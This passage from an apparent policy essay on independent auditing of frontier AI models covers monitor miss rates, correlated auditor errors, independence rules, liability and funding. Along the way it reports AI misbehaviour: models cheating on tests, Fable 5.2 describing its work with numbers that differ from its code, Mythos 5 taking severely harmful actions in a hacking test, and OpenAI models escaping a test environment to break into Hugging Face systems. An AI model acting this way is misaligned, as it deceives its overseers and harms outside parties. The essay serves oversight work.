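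Another option is to check the tool against real cases that people have already found. AISI did this with an AI monitor that looks for models cheating on tests. It compared the monitor's results with examples of cheating that staff had identified by hand, and reported the monitor's counts as lower bounds because the monitor might have missed some cases. That is good practice, but cheating that people can spot is probably easier for a monitor to spot too, so the true miss rate may be higher than the measured one.

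The overlap between two auditors' findings is a reliable guide to how many flaws they missed only if their errors are independent. Suppose each finds 30 flaws, and 18 of these are the same. The second auditor then found 18 of the first one's 30, or 60%. If their errors are independent, the second auditor's own 30 finds should be 60% of all the flaws, which makes 50 in total. But there could be another 50 that neither auditor can detect, and the calculation would still give 50. Gorbett and colleagues note that methods that estimate error rates from agreement fail when models share errors.

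One proposed check gives the auditor model two claims of which exactly one must be true, such as "the filter was on at launch" and "the filter was off at launch", and has it judge each separately. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, so the check doesn't require independent models or anyone who knows the right answers. In a worked example, two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in ten. In six of those ten, both also accept the true claim, which exposes the error. In the other four, they reject the true claim, so their verdicts look just like correct ones. The check therefore gives only a minimum error rate, and it is least informative for consistent models, which are the ones an auditor would most want to use.

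### Realistic tests and human review

Auditors that work from the same list of scenarios will all miss a flaw that shows up only in a scenario not on the list. Anthropic's pre-release audits did not detect the misalignment behind the cybersecurity incidents it later disclosed. They had never included a hacking exercise that couldn't be solved within the permitted limits and that had mixed signs of being simulated and real. When Anthropic later built such a test, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Running the old scenarios many more times would probably still have missed this flaw, although it was easy to find once someone had thought of the right scenario.

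Real use is a good source of situations that test designers didn't think of. An auditor with access to usage logs can turn puzzling incidents into new tests, and can compare how often a behavior occurs in tests and in real use. OpenAI has started to track that gap. It would be useful to include it in audit reports, because if a model takes shortcuts in 2% of tests and 10% of real tasks, the test results understate how often it does so in use. An auditor without access to logs can at least run each test with and without a hint about the test's purpose and publish both results.

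Reviewers usually read the conversations that an agent has flagged as worst. This catches false alarms, and it rescued the saboteur game, but it can't reveal what the agent failed to flag. To find that, a person has to read a random sample of the unflagged conversations. If a reviewer reads 300 and finds nothing, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the unflagged conversations contain a problem the reviewer would have recognized. If the reviewer recognizes only 70% of problems, the limit for all problems is about 1.4%. The reviewer will have blind spots too, but they are less likely than a second model's to match the agent's.

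A person reviewing an automated grader's verdicts has to check the model's claims against its work, because a hurried reviewer could overrule a correct verdict. Fable 5.2 scored almost no cheating on most of peralice's tests. When peralice skimmed the few attempts that the automated grader had marked as cheating, the model's descriptions of its work sounded honest, and peralice at first suspected a bug in the grader. A closer look showed that the numbers in those descriptions differed from the ones in the model's code, and that the grader had been right.

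### How people compare

The little evidence on how often human auditors miss serious flaws in AI models comes from auditing games. Human teams did better than Anthropic's agent at finding the hidden goal in the 2025 game, but that comparison covers only one target model and used AI models much older than today's. The miss rate in real audits is unknown because nobody knows how many flaws the audited models had.

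Kohli's study found that human annotators judged more independently than the nine models. Their judgments were worth 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, depending on the dataset, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the models. So people make overlapping mistakes too, but less often. The comparison somewhat favors people because the right answers came from a human majority. The annotators were also judging short texts and were not professional auditors.

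If people's errors overlap less with the agent's than another AI's errors do, a second opinion from a person could be worth more than one from another AI, even if the person is no more accurate than the agent. A fairly simple test would be to have professional auditors and a current agent examine the same 40 models, half of them with planted flaws, and count the flaws missed by the people, by the agent, and by both.

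## Independence and responsibility when part of an audit is automated

A human auditor may notice flaws that an AI agent misses, but the company being audited can give that person reasons to overlook them. The published proposals therefore include many rules about auditors' finances and careers. These rules were written mostly for human auditors and need some adapting when a developer's own model does much of the auditing.

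### What independence requires of people

Brundage and colleagues don't want lead auditors to own shares directly in the company they audit. Other team members could keep their shares if they disclosed them. A strict ban could leave too few auditors, since many qualified people hold shares in a frontier developer, often because they used to work there, and shares in a private company are hard to sell quickly.

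Limits on income from one client are harder to apply because there are so few frontier developers. In other fields, a client that supplies more than 10% or 15% of an auditing firm's fees counts as a threat to the firm's independence. An AI auditor could easily exceed those limits. A firm that audited all six companies in the White House accord for equal fees, and had no other income, would get almost 17% from each. To keep each below 10%, it would have to earn more than 40% of its income elsewhere.

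People moving between a developer and an auditor, in either direction, would have to wait out a cooling-off period. Where a long wait would exclude too many experts, Brundage and colleagues suggest giving recent employees narrow technical tasks under an independent lead auditor. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) add that evaluators should not sell advice to the companies they evaluate. US law has restricted such sales by financial auditors since 2002.

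The proposals agree that an auditor's pay must not depend on the audit's result. But an auditor on a fixed fee may still fear losing the next contract or access to the next model.

Auditors also need the freedom to choose their methods and publish their findings. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes letting the company redact narrowly defined kinds of sensitive information and leaving the evaluator in control of everything else. METR had less protection in its October review, which Anthropic could have vetoed.

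Kalkar and colleagues also write that evaluators and developers' employees often know each other socially and have similar ideas about which AI risks matter. Rules about money don't address this problem, because an auditor with no shares and no job offer could still fail to ask a question that nobody in that circle asks.

### AEF-1 and an overseer for auditors

The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard turns several of these principles into minimum conditions. It is stricter about shares than Brundage and colleagues, because anyone who directly owns shares in the company, or whose immediate family does, must stay out of the evaluation. Evaluators' pay can't depend on the result, and they must disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on the company. Evaluators decide what to measure and what counts as a failure. A company can still impose tight limits on access and publication,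 but evaluators must tell readers what those limits are, as well as who they are and what they examined.

AEF-1 is a voluntary standard that evaluators wrote themselves. Brundage and colleagues want a stronger institution to back such standards. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created after the Enron scandal to oversee the firms that audit public companies. An AI version would set standards, accredit auditors, inspect their work, and fine them or withdraw their accreditation. It would be a private nonprofit so that it could pay more than the government does, but government would have final approval of its standards. Several governments could appoint board members, many of whom would come from outside both AI and auditing, so that no single government or industry controlled it.

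Kalkar and colleagues describe how inspections might work. The overseer would review some audits at random, as well as those that had high stakes or had drawn a credible complaint. If an auditor's conclusion lacked support, the auditor would have to redo the analysis at its own expense. Serious or repeated failures would stop it from taking new work.

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for a body modeled on FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, to test developers' models before release. A PCAOB for AI would instead check the auditors. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026), in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, warn that FINRA-style bodies depend on industry money. Even a board with a majority of public members can drift from the public's priorities as those members acquire new interests.

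### When the auditor is partly software

When an auditor uses an AI model, the model's developer may have a strong interest in the result. Claude might be too lenient if an auditor uses it to examine Anthropic. If the auditor uses Claude to examine OpenAI, the tool comes from a competitor, and OpenAI's confidential records might pass through that competitor's computers. The strongest auditing models come from the companies that most need auditing, so an auditor can't always avoid both problems without accepting a weaker tool. Running an open model on the auditor's own machines keeps the records away from competitors and prevents the model's developer from changing it during the audit. Using models from several developers makes favoritism less likely, although the models may share blind spots.

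An auditor can also depend on a supplier as heavily as on a client. Suppose an auditor earns only 5% of its income from a developer but runs all its agents on that developer's model. The developer could raise the price, change the model or close the account just before a critical report. A limit on income from any one client would not prevent this. Auditors should disclose which companies supply their models, and keep a second model tested and ready to use.

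A tool can move from a developer to an auditor, much as an employee can. Anthropic built Petri before giving it to Meridian Labs. The rule for recent employees fits this case well. An auditor could use a tool built by the auditee, but only for a narrow task and under the supervision of someone independent who has checked the tool. The auditor shouldn't use it to set the audit's scope or draw its conclusion.

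An automated auditor's independence depends partly on who supplies its computing power, much as a human auditor's depends on who pays. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have enough computing power for repeated tests, as well as technical support from the auditee. An auditee that supplies the computing power can influence the result by limiting the amount, without disclosing that it has done so. An agent with enough for 10,000 attack requests will probably find more holes in the cyberattack filter than one with enough for 500. The two sides should agree on the amount before testing starts, including a reserve that the auditor can use without asking.

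If the auditee also supplies the interface through which the agent works, it could see every question, learn what the auditor suspects, and fix one embarrassing answer during the audit. Brundage and colleagues want secure test environments that the auditee can neither watch nor influence, and they want companies to promise not to keep the test questions or train on them. To check that promise, an auditor can include canary data, which are distinctive strings of text that should never appear in a later model's answers.

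If the tool is public, as Petri is, the company can practice on its own copy, so the auditor has to keep the test scenarios private. The overseer should still be able to inspect them.

### Who answers for the conclusion

In July and August 2026, METR and another research group, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating an incident in which OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Charnock and colleagues write that the incident was so large that the investigators had to give much of the analysis to "often-unreliable AI agents".

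The main argument for having a named person answer for the conclusion is that nobody can fine such an agent, question it under oath or take away its license if it makes a serious mistake. A person can also decide that the evidence is too limited to support any conclusion, even when the software has produced one. Brundage and colleagues cite research showing that financial audits improved when lead auditors had to sign them. They recommend signatures partly to discourage independent auditors from acting as a front for a subcontractor with a conflict of interest. Someone who signs an agent's work without checking it is acting as a front in much the same way.

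The opposite view is that people are the weak point, because a human auditor may want next year's contract or a job at the company. A fixed program has no such incentives, both sides can read it beforehand, and another auditor can run it again. Paid experts have a poor record. Before the 2008 financial crisis, a bank that couldn't get a top rating for its securities from one agency could go to another. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) cites research on financial auditing in which such incentives systematically biased findings in management's favor.

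The second view is right about the test itself and wrong about everything around it.

The company can still apply pressure beforehand, when it and the auditor agree on definitions. If they settle on a lenient definition of "blocked", the program will give the cyberattack filter a high score every time, without further pressure. If the program calls a model through an API, its scoring may also change when the provider updates the model.

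The program and the human auditor can each serve as a check on the other. The audit report could show the program's result next to the auditor's conclusion, and the auditor would have to explain any difference. If a company persuaded an auditor to ignore a failed test, the failure would still appear in the report. But the auditor's signature means little unless the auditor has checked enough of the program's work to defend it.

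### What financial auditors may delegate

Financial auditors already have rules on how much to check. In June 2024 the PCAOB amended two standards to cover technology-assisted analysis, in which auditors use software to analyze electronic information. For example, software can match every sale in a year with a shipping record and a payment, where a person might check 50. The amendments neither require nor forbid such tools, and are meant to make auditors less likely to sign an opinion without enough suitable evidence. The PCAOB acted partly because its oversight had found auditors breaking existing standards in this area, according to its *amendments related to certain aspects of designing and performing audit procedures*.

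Even when software does the matching, the auditor has to consider whether the data are reliable. If a company hands over bank records that it has received and stored, the auditor must find out how the company handled them and whether it could have altered them. A launch register read by an AI auditor needs the same check, because even an accurate summary is unreliable if the register was altered.

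The auditor also has to follow up on what the software finds. If 40 sales have no matching payment, the auditor can't assume they are glitches. CPA Practice Advisor's *PCAOB Adopts New Rules for Auditors on Technology-Aided Analysis* reports that a "test of details" means applying suitable procedures to each item selected. In an AI audit, auditors would therefore have to investigate every launch the software flags, or at least say how many they did not investigate.

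Another rule is that an analysis can serve two purposes only if the auditor designed it for both. Auditing agents are often good at finding leads, such as a few alarming cases in a set of transcripts. But the auditor can't cite a search designed only to find such cases as evidence that there are no others.

The precedent is weaker for tools that have to make judgments. Matching invoices is arithmetic, but an auditing agent may have to decide whether a model's answer was deceptive. The amendments deal more with the data and the follow-up than with whether a tool judges correctly. Kalkar and colleagues would fill that gap by requiring evidence of what a method can detect and under what conditions. US nuclear regulators do something similar when they compare computer models of reactor accidents with experimental data. For an auditing agent, the equivalent is the measured share of deliberately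 planted flaws that it misses.

Kalkar and colleagues also suggest slipping simulated cases into evaluators' routine work, as some forensic laboratories do. An overseer could test auditing agents in the same way whenever their underlying model changes.

The PCAOB's amendments apply to financial years that begin on or after December 15, 2025. For most companies, the first audits under them will finish in early 2027, so it is too early to say how well they work.

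### Liability

In the same month that the PCAOB clarified the use of software in audits, it also widened personal responsibility by tightening the rule on when individual auditors are liable for their firms' violations (CFO Brew, 2024).

AI auditors may face claims much larger than they can pay. A $500,000 fee is 0.05% of the $1 billion in damage that counts as a catastrophe under California's law. A developer might also sue over an honest finding that caused its share price to fall. Brundage and colleagues fear that auditors will sensibly refuse to examine the riskiest systems, which most need auditing.

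*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that researchers who probe models without a contract risk legal threats or losing their access, which has led to calls for a legal safe harbor. Brundage and colleagues support a narrow one for researchers and auditors who act in good faith and follow established practice. They don't want it to create a gap where neither the developer nor the auditor is liable.

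The FRONTIER Act's immunity for licensed verifiers is much broader. According to Kalkar and colleagues, a company that passes verification under a new Connecticut pilot program can use the result as supporting evidence in civil cases. A mistaken pass could therefore make it harder for a victim to win a case against the developer.

Automation adds a third party that can deny responsibility, the agent's maker. Suppose an agent overlooks a weakness in the filter and attackers use it to shut down a hospital. The developer could point to the audit, the auditor could blame the agent, and the maker could point to a license that disclaims liability. Kalkar and colleagues want one lead organization to remain accountable when several evaluators work together, and the same rule would work when an agent does part of the audit. The auditor should answer for the agent because it chose to use it, and could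 then seek compensation from the maker.

A safe harbor could depend on how the auditor used the tool. An auditor would have a good claim to protection if they had measured the tool's miss rate, recorded its version and read a random sample of its work, but not if they had forwarded its report unread.

### Paying auditors without the client's money

Brundage and colleagues list several alternatives to having the audited company pay for its audit, including insurers, industry levies and funds run by a regulator, but say the evidence is too limited to recommend one. Insurers are attractive because they lose money if an audit is wrong. However, they lose only what they have insured, and the losses from a catastrophe might far exceed the limit of any policy.

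Koivula and Tlaie propose that each leading developer pay 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. Using 2025 figures, they estimate this at $10 million to $50 million. If that is each company's contribution, it would cover the several million dollars a year that Brundage and colleagues estimate for continuous auditing of a developer, with money left for tools. Assessors would also have to rotate between companies. But the fund would start as a voluntary industry project, so a developer that disliked the assessors' findings could stop paying.

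Kalkar and colleagues would make payment into a fund compulsory. A separate administrator would compare evaluators' plans on quality before price, assign the work and pay evaluators as they finished each stage. Evaluators would get no bonus for a favorable result or for finding more failures. A company could object to an evaluator only over a documented conflict of interest or lack of qualifications. Some of the authors belong to organizations that evaluate AI and might benefit from such a fund, but the design directly addresses evaluators' fear of losing a client.

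Its precedents are only partial. Public companies must pay fees to fund the PCAOB, which oversees auditors, but they still choose and pay their own auditors. A closer precedent is Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, which can appoint an expert to review a financial firm and make the firm pay. Meta put an initial $130 million into an irrevocable trust for its Oversight Board, which reviews decisions about content on Meta's platforms, but the board still relies on Meta for further funding.

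Independent funding also has to cover the tools. Nguyen and colleagues want AI companies to pay for shared testing infrastructure, but want the standards that define "safe" to be funded only from outside the industry. That division is sensible for computers and data formats but harder to maintain for an auditing agent, because the instructions to its judge model may define what counts as deception or a blocked attack. Those instructions are part of the standard, so the developers shouldn't pay for writing them.

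Brundage and colleagues wanted progress on alternative payment models by the end of 2026. The six companies in the White House accord are due to hire their auditors by the same date, and each will choose its own.
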